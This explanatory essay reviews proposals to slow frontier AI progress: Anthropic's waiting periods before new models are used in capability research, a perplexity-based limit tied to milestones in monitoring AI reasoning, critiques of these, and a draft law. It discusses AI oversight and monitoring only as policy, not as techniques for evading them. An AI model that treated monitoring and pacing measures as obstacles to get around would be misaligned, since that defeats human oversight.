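In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He was mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same faster. Pachocki took a similar view that month, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

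Anthropic took its first steps on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models' capabilities. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

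Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, slowing to 50 would not be enough, and the 14-day offer is more like slowing to 85. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

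The fog comparison fits the 14-day wait but applies less well to slowing down in general. Slowing down gives a driver who can see a little way ahead more time to brake, but only delays the crash for one who can see nothing. How much slowing helps therefore depends on whether testers can recognise danger before they reach it. Amodei rejects stopping altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because AI could bring great benefits, such as cures for diseases. These are real drawbacks of a pause, and they grow with its length.

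A different design would stop growth at a fixed point until safety work catches up. Pachocki would set that point by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This design has one important advantage over a fixed wait, which is that if the safeguard is late, the pause lasts longer and growth does not resume without it.

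One of the measure's weaknesses is easy to fix. Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 900 units. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their errors per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, so the second model would appear to have reached that range while the first appeared far from it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily test every company's models on the same text, which would help. The score would also have to be calculated per character or per word instead of per token.

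Progress after the first stage of training is a more serious problem. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that a limit of this kind has three drawbacks that a full pacing system would have to address. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights two of Anthropic's concerns: companies would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

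The first concern is well founded. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after the first stage of training, according to Lorica, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those scores come from Epoch AI's index, as their size suggests, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A company could have made that progress without crossing a limit based on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing models need only more training after the first stage to become superhuman AI researchers.

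The second concern is what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not yet used. If someone lifts or breaks the limit, capabilities could quickly jump most of the way back to the old trend, which would be harder to monitor than steady growth. A developer that never accepted the limit could also obtain the unused methods through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because time gained now is valuable unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer to restrict the search for better training methods as well. That would prevent an overhang, but inspectors would have to police what researchers study, which is much more intrusive than checking a finished model's score.

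Companies that set their own limits also have a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is right about the race between companies but the wrong person to manage it, since Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader. Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

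The draft SAFE AI Act would deal with both problems by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A legal limit would bind companies that would never accept one voluntarily, and evaluators working inside those companies could check compliance. The government would need a measure of growth that companies can't easily get around, so it should combine perplexity with test results, the amount of reinforcement learning and the share of research that AI performs. It would also have to decide how much growth is too much, using evidence that comes largely from the companies. American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a strict limit that lasted for years would require an agreement with China or another way to slow those developers.

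Timing may be the draft's greatest weakness. If the growth limits have the same 18-month wait as most of its provisions, they could not begin before mid-2028, after the year Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers. Congress could instead let temporary growth limits start as early as the draft's emergency powers do, using whatever measures the companies have agreed to share by then.
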